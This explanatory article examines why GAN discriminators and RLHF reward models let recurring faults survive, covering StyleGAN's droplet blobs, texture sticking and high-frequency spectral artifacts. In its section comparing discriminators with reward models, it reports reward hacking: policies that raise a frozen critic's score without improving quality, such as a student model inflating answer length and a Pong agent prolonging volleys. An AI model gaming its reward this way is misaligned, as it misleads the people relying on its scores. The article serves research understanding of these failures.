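# Why adversarial critics leave systematic artifacts unpenalized in the outputs they judge

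## How critics train other models, and why a recurring fault should not survive

Many AI models learn from a critic, a second model that scores their outputs, such as images or answers to questions. Training adjusts the first model so that its later outputs score higher. This is useful wherever people can recognise good work but cannot write down a rule for it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the critic learns to tell generated samples from real ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and most later chatbots, the critic learns to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers now also prompt language models to judge other models' work, or to argue against each other in debates.

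A critic of this kind should be good at removing recurring faults, yet trained models often have them. A systematic artifact is a fault or habit that recurs across most of a model's outputs and sets them apart from good or real ones. One badly drawn hand in a thousand pictures is too rare to count, and a blurred background doesn't count if it is just as common in real photographs. Most pictures from NVIDIA's image generator StyleGAN, for example, contained a small blob like a water droplet. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, called this "puzzling, as the discriminator should be able to detect it".

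### The GAN game

The puzzle rests on theory from the paper that introduced GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) sets up a game between two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image x, real or generated, and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

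Each network has a loss, a number that training pushes down. For one real image x and one generated image G(z), the discriminator's loss is

−log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z)))

which is small when real images get values near 1 and generated images get values near 0. The generator's loss is log(1 − D(G(z))), which falls as the discriminator rates generated images more highly. Training alternates between the two networks, usually one small update each. The generator's update comes from the gradient of the discriminator's output, meaning the way that output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. The discriminator therefore supplies a direction for altering the image as well as a grade.

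Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat in that region. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point but has a much steeper slope there.

### The optimal discriminator and the recurring mark

How well could a discriminator do if nothing limited it? Hold the generator fixed, and write p_data(x) for how likely the image x is among real images and p_gen(x) for how likely it is among generated ones. At each x, the best discriminator maximises p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

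D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

The optimal discriminator D∗ assigns 3/4 to an image that is three times as likely among real pictures as among generated ones. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, D∗ is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the generator's unique optimum. They also proved that training reaches it if both networks have enough capacity (roughly, if they can represent enough distinctions) and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step.

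Suppose that every generated image has a small mark in one corner and no real image has it. For any marked image, p_data(x) is zero, so D∗(x) is zero, however lifelike the rest of the picture is. The discriminator maximises the average of log D over real images plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones. This sum equals −log 4 (about −1.39) against a perfect generator and 0 when the discriminator makes no mistakes. The mark alone raises it to 0, the worst possible result for the generator.

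A simple discriminator that looked only at that corner could catch the mark, and every training batch would contain fresh evidence that marked images are generated. Even if the mark appeared in only 90% of generated images and in 1% of real ones, a discriminator that ignored everything else should still give marked images a value of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 0.011. A fault in one generated image out of a thousand turns up in few batches and barely changes the average loss, so by this argument the rare faults are the ones that should survive.

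Real discriminators fall short of the optimal discriminator, D∗. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) points out that computing D∗ is infeasible, and that the standard argument assumes a very expressive discriminator and a very large number of examples. Neither assumption holds in practice. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) adds that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones will, with probability 1, have no image in common. A discriminator can then separate its two training sets perfectly even when the underlying distributions are identical, and training pushes it towards that overfitted answer and away from D∗.

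Both objections undermine the claim that a GAN will reproduce the whole distribution of real images. They seem to weaken the narrower argument about recurring marks less, because a mark in every generated image is a simple regularity that a discriminator can learn without memorising anything or seeing exponentially many examples.

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even after the 25 passes, when the generated images looked remarkably good. They also proved that, under conditions GANs typically meet, there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero at almost every real and generated image. Such a discriminator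 gives a generated image and every slightly altered version of it the same value, 0, so the generator can't learn which changes would make the image more convincing. As a discriminator approaches this ideal, the generator's updates shrink towards zero under the original loss and become unstable under the steeper one.

A discriminator can detect a flaw without training the generator to correct it. If one flaw is enough to bring the discriminator's score to 0, repairing any other flaw doesn't raise the score while the first remains. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to add the same kind of noise to real and generated images before the discriminator receives them, so that the two sets overlap.

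Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, have replaced GANs as the dominant way to generate images. But discriminators are still widely used to compress slow diffusion models into fast ones, as in *ROAD* (2026), which generates images from text in a single step, and *AAD-1* (2026), which does the same for streaming video. In language, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) train a small "student" model against a discriminator that tells the student's answers from those of a stronger "teacher".

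### Learning from human choices

A GAN needs real samples to imitate. For many tasks, such samples don't exist or are mediocre, but people can still say which of two answers is better. RLHF trains a critic on those choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being trained is called the policy.

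In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They published a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model, a language model with an added output layer, took a post and a summary y and returned a single number, r(y).

To connect scores with choices, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model from statistics. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that the first of two items wins is its strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength of y is e raised to the power r(y), the chance that a person prefers y1 to y2 becomes σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. When the person did choose y1, the loss is

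−log σ(r(y1) − r(y2))

With scores of 2 and 1, the model gives the chosen summary a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. The comparisons therefore do not determine a unique reward function, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

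In the last step, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Text consists of discrete words, so the gradient cannot flow back through it as it does through pixels. The policy gets one number for a whole summary, with no indication of which words raised or lowered it.

Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], from the score. Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to the summary, π₀(y) is the probability under the model from which training started, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained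 only by imitation.

### Two differences between discriminators and reward models

A discriminator and a reward model can learn the same kind of score, so the loss function does not separate them. Ma and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry critic trained on pairs of teacher and student answers has an optimal score of log[p_teacher(y)/p_student(y)], plus a constant for each prompt. The optimal GAN discriminator contains the same kind of ratio, since log[D∗/(1 − D∗)] equals log[p_data/p_gen].

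Discriminators and reward models differ first in the material they compare. A discriminator always has real samples to compare with the generator's, so anything peculiar to the generator helps to tell them apart. A reward model usually compares model outputs with each other, so a habit that both outputs share can cancel out. However, some of the pairs in the summarisation study included a summary written by a person.

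Discriminators and reward models also differ in when they are trained. A discriminator is a co-trained critic, which means it keeps learning from the generator's current outputs, so a new trick stops working once the discriminator has caught up. Developers usually freeze a reward model before reinforcement learning begins, and the policy can then drift into kinds of output that the reward model was never trained on. Reward hacking means raising a critic's score in this way without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

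Chi and colleagues isolated the effect of updating the discriminator during training. In one run, they trained a discriminator on a student's answers, then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 training steps, the student produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than the teacher's. In the other run, they kept updating the discriminator, and training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *CoRe* (2026) reports a similar finding for video, where a fixed reward model's score rose during training while image quality fell.

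The problem has existed since the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned video games from human comparisons. When the researchers gathered those comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys.

Frozen and co-trained critics differ only in degree, though. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, and developers can fit a new reward model between rounds. Co-training also has weaknesses. Ma and colleagues observe that a discriminator trained only on a student's latest answers can become worse at detecting a failure that has temporarily disappeared from them. When they mixed older answers back in, the discriminator's accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times. The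 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also raises the risk that a critic and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on a shared error.

### Detection, penalty and the ability to change

A systematic artifact disappears only if the critic detects it, the detection lowers the score enough, and the model under training can produce something else. If any of these conditions fails, the artifact remains. The three failures look alike from the outside but need different repairs, so it is worth finding out which one occurred.

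A critic detects an artifact only if its score depends on the artifact in some way. A difference that does not affect the score is a blind spot. A proofreader who works from black-and-white printouts will never object to a logo in the wrong colour, however carefully they read and however many copies contain the error. Harsher marking would not help, because the proofreader needs colour printouts to see the error.

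The penalty for an artifact is how much the score would rise if only the artifact were removed. It has to be comparable to the gains available from other changes. Suppose a teacher notices every spelling mistake but takes off at most two marks in a hundred for spelling. A student with one evening left will sensibly spend it on the argument, and the mistakes will recur in the next essay. The perfect discriminator described by Arjovsky and Bottou also fails to penalize individual faults, but for an unusual reason. It gives every generated image the lowest possible score, so removing one fault doesn't raise the score.

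The model under training must be able to change. A generator's architecture can cause a fault that no change to its weights will remove, even when the critic detects and penalizes it. A policy can also get stuck because of the training procedure. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the policy already produces occasionally, so if every answer has the same fault, there is no answer without it to strengthen. The penalty for departing from the starting model adds to the difficulty, because it discourages the policy from unlearning any fault that the starting model already had.

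## Blobs in StyleGAN faces: an artifact the generator depended on

Most of StyleGAN's pictures contain droplet-like blobs, the kind of recurring fault that a discriminator should remove most easily. Karras and colleagues found a blob in the generator's intermediate results for nearly every image, including images whose final version showed no obvious sign of one. They traced the blobs to a single step in the generator's design.

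### How normalization erases strength and a spike restores it

StyleGAN builds a picture in stages, starting from a 4×4 grid and doubling the resolution until it reaches 1024×1024 pixels. At each stage, the unfinished picture consists of up to 512 feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of hair, is present at each position. Layers called convolutions combine the maps of one stage into new ones, and a last layer turns maps into colours. The blob first appears in the maps at a resolution of about 64×64 and gets stronger at every later stage.

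The random numbers that determine a picture also set its "styles", which strengthen some maps and weaken others. Users can apply the styles of one face at the coarse stages and those of another at the fine stages, and so mix the two. But a style may amplify a map tenfold or more, and later layers can't work with such values unless something first brings them back into range. StyleGAN does this with adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which replaces each value x in a map with

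σ_y · (x − μ)/σ + μ_y

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that one map over all its positions. The style supplies the new standard deviation σ_y and mean μ_y.

Suppose the map for hair contains values in the hundreds, while the map for spectacles is almost flat because this face has none. After the division by σ, both maps have a standard deviation of 1. The style can rescale them, but the scaling doesn't depend on what the maps contained, so the relative strength of the two patterns in this picture is lost.

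Karras and colleagues proposed that the blob carries this information through the normalization. In a map of 128×128 positions whose ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1, raising a single position to a height h makes the variance of the whole map roughly 1 + h²/16,384. With h = 128, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary values to about 70% of their former size. With h = 1,280, the standard deviation is about 10, and they shrink to a tenth. The height of one spike therefore sets the scale of the other values in the map, and training can find weights that produce a spike of the right height. As a side effect, later layers carry the spike into the picture.

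Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, calculated how large such a spike is after normalization. Let the high values cover a fraction α of the map and average μ₁, and let the rest average μ₂. The mean of the map is αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂, so the spike stands (1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₂) above it. If the values within each group differ little compared with the gap between the groups, the standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)) · (μ₁ − μ₂). Dividing the first expression by the second gives a normalized height of about

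√((1 − α)/α)

The gap between the groups cancels out, so the height of the spike depends only on its area. For one pixel in a 128×128 map, α is 1/16,384 and the height is √16,383, or about 128 standard deviations. For a facial feature that fills a quarter of the map, the height is only √3, or about 1.7. Instance normalization therefore greatly exaggerates anything small and intense.

### Images without the blob, and a generator without AdaIN

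In perhaps 0.1% of images, the blob fails to form and the picture is badly broken. Karras and colleagues compared the feature maps of one such image with those of a successful one. The two looked alike at 64×64, but at 128×128 only the successful image had a blob. Without one, the failed image's facial features came out of normalization too strong. They overshot at 256×256, and several stray blobs formed in the following stages. Karras and colleagues concluded that the generator "fully relies" on the blob.

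Deleting the normalization step altogether removed the blobs and slightly improved measured image quality, but it also took away the ability to control styles separately at each scale. For the next version, StyleGAN2, the researchers therefore replaced AdaIN with a method they called weight demodulation. It adjusts the weights of a convolution and leaves the maps themselves alone. Write w_ijk for the weight that links input map i to output map j at position k in the convolution's small window, and s_i for the style's scaling of input map i. The new weight is

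s_i w_ijk / √(Σ (s_i w_ijk)² + ε)

where the sum runs over i and k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the input values were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the square root would equal the standard deviation of output map j, and dividing by it would bring that map back to 1. The divisor depends on the weights and the style but never on the contents of the map. A pattern that is faint in one particular picture can therefore stay faint, and a spike no longer changes the values around it.

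Demodulation removed the blobs from the images and the feature maps. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, moved only from 4.40 to 4.39 on faces (lower is better). Precision, the share of generated images that resemble the training data, fell from 0.721 to 0.702. Recall, the share of the training data that the generator can reproduce, rose from 0.399 to 0.425.

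Demodulation is still in use. Latent diffusion models rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and developers often train it partly against a discriminator. In *LiteVAE* (2024), Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues found areas with excessively large values in the feature maps of such a network. They attributed these to a related form of normalization and evened out the maps with a variant of demodulation.

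### Too costly to drop, whether or not the discriminator detected it

A generator improves through many small changes to its weights. In StyleGAN, a change that shrank the spike would also have made the rest of the map too strong and damaged the face. Even a discriminator that penalized every blob would presumably penalize a damaged face much more, so training would keep the blob. A good face with no blob would have scored best, but AdaIN made it hard for the generator to reach that result through small changes.

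This explanation works equally well if the discriminator never detected the blob. Demodulation gave the generator another way to preserve the strength of its feature maps, so the spike was no longer useful and would have disappeared with or without a penalty.

The nearly unchanged FID is only weak evidence that the discriminator was insensitive to blobs. FID relies on an image classifier, and Karras and colleagues point out that such classifiers depend more on texture than on shape. They show two sets of generated cat pictures with the same FID of 8.53, though one contains recognisable cats far more often. The discriminator is a different network with different training, so it may respond to blobs differently. The fall in precision may also have offset some improvement in FID from removing the blobs.

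There is also a hint that the discriminator did penalize the blobs. They were sometimes hard to see in the final image even though they dominated the feature maps, which would make sense if training had pushed the generator to make them less visible. Painting the blobs out of finished images and measuring how much the discriminator's score rises would test this directly, but the published evidence concerns the generator and does not include this test.

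Language models provide separate evidence that networks use spikes to control scale. They too contain a few values far larger than the rest, next to normalization steps. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the StyleGAN case as a precedent and reports experiments that changed these values while training models with two billion parameters. In the unmodified model, the largest value was about 6,000. Training broke down when values were capped at 100. With a cap of 1,000, it finished with a slightly worse final loss (1.970 instead of 1.964). Adding gates, small learned components that rescale values directly, instead of a cap reduced the largest value to about 430 and improved the loss to 1.951. As with demodulation, the spikes shrank without harm once the network had another way to set its scale.

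These language models learned by predicting the next word, with no discriminator, so a network can come to depend on spikes without adversarial training. Their spikes also do little direct harm to the output, because they stay in a few fixed channels that the model multiplies by weights as small as 0.004 right after normalization. StyleGAN's spike occupies one position in every feature map, and a convolution applies the same weights at every position, which probably made the blob harder to suppress before it reached the picture.

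### A rival account: noise that normalization amplifies

Tan and colleagues also blame instance normalization, but they describe the blob as an accident. StyleGAN adds random noise to its feature maps at every stage to vary the fine detail. With hundreds of maps in a layer, one is likely to contain an unusually high value somewhere in the background, which training has shaped less than the face. Normalization exaggerates that value, and later convolutions spread it to the other maps. When the researchers generated the same face several times with different noise, the blob moved while the face hardly changed, which supports their account.

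Their own further experiments count against noise as the origin of the blobs. The researchers retrained StyleGAN several times, each time undoing one of the changes made since its predecessor, Progressive GAN. The blobs persisted when they removed the noise, which influences where a blob appears but is not needed for one to form. The blobs disappeared only when they replaced instance normalization with pixel normalization, which divides the values at each position by their typical size across all the maps. A spike then affects only its own position, and the maps keep their relative strengths. The faces lost some quality, but a learned mixture of the two methods recovered most of it.

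The broken images favour the view that the blob had a function, but they are weaker evidence than they first seem. If nearly every image generated during training contained a spike, whatever its cause, the later layers would have adjusted to its effect on scale, and an image without one would come out wrong. The broken images therefore show that the finished generator needed the blob, but not why the first blobs arose. Demodulation can't decide between the accounts either, because it removes both the amplification and the need for a spike. Both accounts may be correct for different stages of training, with normalization first enlarging a chance spike and the generator then coming to rely on it.

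### Discriminator scores for faulty images in Progressive GAN

Progressive GAN doesn't produce the blobs, but it has many other faults, and researchers did examine its discriminator's scores. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) used written criteria to sort its images into normal ones and artifacts. For example, a face counted as an artifact if the neck was missing or the hair merged with the background, and a bedroom counted as one if it had no bed. By these criteria, 38.71% of the faces, 16.79% of the churches and 40.91% of the bedrooms were artifacts.

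The researchers plotted the discriminator's scores for faces with and without faults. The two distributions overlapped so much that the score was a poor guide to which images were faulty. Images with worse faults did not reliably score lower, and two images with similar background problems received different scores.

Overlapping scores are weak evidence of a blind spot, because two faces differ in many ways besides their faults, and a discriminator's score responds to some of those differences. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) found that scores from the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later model in the series, varied systematically with qualities of the image and of the face, in ways that affected images unequally by race and gender. A faulty picture with favoured colours could therefore outscore a clean one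 without them, even if the discriminator penalized the fault. Measuring the penalty requires comparing an image with a copy that lacks only the fault.

Tousi and colleagues came close to making such copies. They trained a classifier on their labels, used it to find the internal units of the generator that were most active in faulty regions, and turned those units down. Human raters then judged 53% of the repaired faces, 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms to be normal. The repair needed no retraining, which suggests that the generator didn't depend on many of these faults the way StyleGAN depended on its blob. But the repair sometimes removed a person's glasses or changed the angle of the face. They evaluated the repaired images with human raters and FID, so their results don't show how much the discriminator would have rewarded the change.

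### Details that stay in place while the picture moves

Gradually changing the random numbers fed to a generator produces a smooth sequence of pictures, such as a head turning. In sequences from StyleGAN2, hair and fur tended to stay at the same pixel positions while the head moved, as if painted on the screen. Karras, Aittala and colleagues called this "texture sticking" in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021).

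They attributed it to unintended information about position inside the generator. Some of this information comes from the image borders and the noise inputs, and some comes from the way the generator enlarges its maps. If it turns a 4×4 grid into an 8×8 grid by copying each value into a 2×2 square, later layers can detect the edges of the squares and so distinguish odd positions from even ones. Repeated at every scale, this provides enough information to compute exact coordinates. Smoother ways of enlarging leave fainter traces, but training can amplify those too. The network can then attach fine detail to coordinates instead of to the surface of the head.

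The discriminator receives still images, and each frame of such a sequence can be a plausible photograph. Even the optimal discriminator D∗ would not penalize sticking, because its value for an image depends only on how likely that image is among real pictures and among generated ones. Sticking concerns which image follows which as the random numbers change. In principle, two generators could produce the same stills equally often, one with sticking and one without, and D∗ would treat them identically. To detect sticking, the critic would have to receive sequences, since extra capacity or training would not help it do so from stills.

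The researchers solved the problem by changing the generator and leaving the discriminator as it was. For StyleGAN3, they added better filters and a margin around the feature maps, and removed the noise inputs. To measure the effect, they shifted the generator's starting grid and checked how closely the output matched a shifted copy of the original picture. On faces that had not been centred and straightened, the match improved from 15.9 to 61.7 decibels, making the average squared error about 38,000 times smaller. FID, which also compares still images, improved from 3.79 to 3.67 on those faces but worsened slightly, from 2.70 to 2.79, on the standard aligned set.

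*Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) found a banding pattern, especially in skin, in nearly every still image among NVIDIA's selected StyleGAN3 samples, but found no such pattern in StyleGAN2's. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, describes the bands as strings of beads and suggests that they may be a subtler form of the droplet, although their cause is unknown.

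In the original StyleGAN, the teeth could keep facing the camera when the head turned, a mismatch visible in a single picture. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, a training method that adds the higher resolutions one at a time. Each resolution serves for a while as the final output, so the generator learns to fill it with the finest detail it can hold, which later interferes with smooth movement. StyleGAN2 dropped the method. StyleGAN3 doesn't use it either, and its generator has far less information about position, yet teeth in its standard face model still failed to move correctly with the head. The StyleGAN3 researchers suspected that the discriminator had learned to give higher scores to images with front teeth at certain pixel positions. If they are right, the discriminator was rewarding the fault, and further changes to the generator alone would not have fixed it. They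 expected redesigning the discriminator to treat all positions alike would help.

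## Fine-grained patterns in GAN images: detectable faults that cost the generator little

StyleGAN2 got rid of the blobs, but its images regularly contain too much of the very finest detail, a fault so faint that people rarely notice it. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) summarised that detail in two numbers per image. A simple classifier given only those numbers distinguished StyleGAN2's faces from real photographs with 99% accuracy. The discriminator is a far larger network, but training the generator against it had not removed the difference.

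### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually has a low frequency, and the weave of a shirt has a higher one. Pixels that alternate between light and dark have the highest frequency a grid can hold. The Fourier transform rewrites an image, without losing information, as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Averaging the strength over all directions at each frequency gives a curve, the image's spectrum. In photographs, this curve falls steeply towards the high frequencies.

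In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) measured how quickly spectral magnitude falls as frequency rises, in the top quarter of the frequency range. In real face photographs, magnitude at first fell with roughly the fourth power of frequency, so a 10% increase in frequency reduced it by about 32%. For most generators the exponent was below 1, so the same increase reduced magnitude by less than 10%. StyleGAN2 stayed closer to real photographs up to higher frequencies, then its spectrum flattened like the others.

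The classifier's two numbers, which measure how strong the fine detail is and how fast it fades, come from this work. With only these two numbers, the classifier reached 99.2% accuracy across five generators. Saving the images as JPEG files at 85% quality cut accuracy to 83.9%, because compression alters fine detail in both real and generated images.

### How enlarging a grid creates a checkerboard

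A generator that enlarges a small grid has to fill in the missing values. One common method puts zeros between the existing values and smooths the result with a learned convolution. The zeros turn a flat row of 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 0.5 plus a wave that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5. The highest possible frequency is then as strong as the average brightness. More generally, *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) showed that inserting zeros copies the small grid's whole spectrum into the new high frequencies.

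If the next convolution is three values wide, with weights a, b and c, its output on the flat row alternates between b and a + c, so it is uniform only if b = a + c. If all three weights are 1, the output is 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions the imbalance multiplies across rows and columns, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, found checkerboard patterns in the output of untrained generators. Training could in principle find weights that cancel these patterns, but this restricts every filter and uses up some of the network's capacity. The patterns disappeared when the researchers enlarged the grid by copying each value to its neighbours instead of using deconvolution.

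Copying and averaging are both forms of interpolation. Averaging neighbouring values, known as bilinear interpolation, smooths the grid and tends to produce the opposite fault. Durall and colleagues found that the resulting images had too little fine detail.

### The case against each network

Durall and colleagues blamed the generator's enlarging steps, called upsampling. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) gave strong evidence for this in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* by changing only the last upsampling step. All 15 of their experiments with zero insertion produced the excess. In 22 of 24 experiments with interpolation, the spectrum roughly matched that of real images. The discriminator's design was the same throughout, and FID barely differed.

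A small change to the generator is therefore enough to prevent the fault in these GANs. The same experiments also show a weakness in the discriminator, because training against it did not make the learned filters smooth away the excess after zero insertion, although they could have.

Upsampling also can't fully explain the excess, because StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation and still has it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, point to the activation functions, the nonlinear operations between convolutions. A convolution can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present, whereas a nonlinear operation creates new ones. For instance, squaring a wave doubles its frequency, since cos²(kt) = ½ + ½cos(2kt). Over many layers, this can push energy to the highest frequencies. When the researchers removed the activation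 functions from an image autoencoder, the rise at those frequencies almost vanished. They also found the rise in diffusion models and in models that generate an image piece by piece, so the fault is not specific to GANs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, attributed these patterns to the discriminator. They took 1,000 real images, altered the strength of their high frequencies, and recorded the average output of StyleGAN's discriminator. The average hardly changed unless they altered a wide band of frequencies.

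One explanation for why discriminators miss fine-grained patterns is that they shrink the image step by step and lose fine detail at each step. Keeping every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, and averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0.5, 0.5, so both methods remove the alternation. This explanation is incomplete because many discriminators apply convolutions at full resolution before they first shrink anything, and those layers could record the alternation in a feature map that survives the shrinking.

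Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, reached the opposite conclusion, that discriminators are too sensitive to high frequencies. They replaced the high frequencies of real images with those of either another real image or a generated one. The discriminator gave lower scores to the images with generated high frequencies. Filtering high frequencies out of both real and generated images during training improved FID by 42.5% for one GAN trained on faces.

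The two findings may be compatible. The discriminator in the swapping experiment worked on 32×32-pixel images, where even the high frequencies contain much visible detail. Chen and colleagues' discriminator worked on 1024×1024-pixel images, and it also responded when the change covered enough of the spectrum.

### Testing the generator alone

To separate the explanations, Schwarz and colleagues tested each network separately. For the generator, they used no discriminator and trained a small version of Progressive GAN's generator to reproduce ten images, each from its own list of random numbers. The loss was the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between pixel values.

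The experiments used faces and artificial images whose spectrum had two equally strong peaks, one at a low frequency and one at a high frequency. The artificial images matter because high frequencies in photographs are nearly always weak, which makes it hard to tell whether a network has trouble with them because they are high or because they are weak.

With bilinear upsampling, the generator learned the low-frequency peak first and had trouble with the high-frequency one throughout. It learned both at about the same speed with zero insertion, but left a checkerboard. When the researchers added a second loss that compared the logarithms of the two spectra, the checkerboard's peak disappeared. The generator had therefore been able to remove the pattern all along, but the squared error penalized it only slightly.

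This follows from Parseval's theorem, under which the sum of squared errors over all pixels equals the sum over all frequencies, up to a constant factor. Suppose a generator doubles a low-frequency wave from magnitude 10 to 20 and a high-frequency wave from 0.01 to 0.02. The squared errors are 100 and 0.0001, so the second is a million times smaller, even though the two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale.

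Diffusion models have a related weakness. According to *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), noise obscures weak fine detail early in the process, so the model gets a poorer training signal for it.

### Testing the discriminator alone

To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the generator with ten blank canvases whose pixels could take any value. Each canvas had a label that matched it to one real image. The discriminator learned to distinguish the canvases from the real images, and its gradient altered the canvases' pixels directly. Any fault that remained could not be due to a generator's architecture.

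On the artificial images, the canvases acquired the low and high peaks at about the same pace. The errors were mostly at frequencies where the real image had little magnitude. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, a plain-language article from the researchers' laboratory, the Autonomous Vision Group, describes a test of this. The researchers filtered a photograph so that its high frequencies became the strong ones, and the discriminator then had trouble with the low frequencies.

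*Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, 2020) reported that GANs learn high frequencies badly no matter how prominent they are in the data. The separate tests narrow this earlier claim, because it held for a generator with bilinear upsampling but not for the discriminators.

Shrinking the image damaged the training signal, as Chen and colleagues had suspected. Schwarz and colleagues compared discriminators that shrink the image in three different ways against a fully connected one, which takes in every pixel at once without shrinking the image. They measured how closely the canvases matched the real images in decibels, where an extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. On faces, the discriminators that shrank the image reached between 24.2 and 25.5 decibels, and the fully connected one reached 28.1. With the fully connected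 discriminator, the visible artifacts in the canvases also disappeared. But a fully connected network becomes impractically large for high-resolution images.

Some of the checkerboarding arises when the gradient passes back from the discriminator to the image. Odena and colleagues point out that this backward step is a form of zero insertion, so some pixels arbitrarily get a much larger gradient than their neighbours. In one of their GANs, the checkerboards were strong when the discriminator's first layer skipped every second position, but very mild with an ordinary first layer.

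Giving such a discriminator more influence can therefore cause artifacts. *VIVAT* (Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) reports grid patterns in an image autoencoder trained partly against a discriminator. The patterns appeared when the discriminator's loss had too much weight, and the paper recommends reducing that weight.

### A fault that is obvious to detect and cheap to keep

A fault can identify an image as generated almost with certainty and still barely raise the generator's loss. The clearest example involves a critic whose score can't change too abruptly. The distance between two images here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of images is the smallest average distance the images in one set must move to turn it into the other. It also equals the largest difference in average score that a critic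 can produce between the sets if its score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Wasserstein GANs train discriminators that approximate such a critic.

Suppose a generator is perfect except that it adds the same pattern v to every image. Moving each image back by v costs the length of v, written ‖v‖, so the Wasserstein distance is at most ‖v‖. Now take a critic that scores an image x by

−(x · v)/‖v‖

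where x · v multiplies the two pixel by pixel and adds up the results. This critic obeys the limit on its slope, and its average score for generated images is lower by exactly ‖v‖. The distance therefore can't be less than ‖v‖ either. Adding the pattern has raised it from zero to exactly the length of v.

Let v be a checkerboard that makes alternate pixels lighter and darker by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale. A colour image of 256×256 pixels has 196,608 values, so

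‖v‖ = √196,608 / 255 ≈ 1.7

If the pixel values of two unrelated photographs typically differ by about a third of the full range, the photographs are about 150 apart. The checkerboard shifts an image by roughly 1% of that distance.

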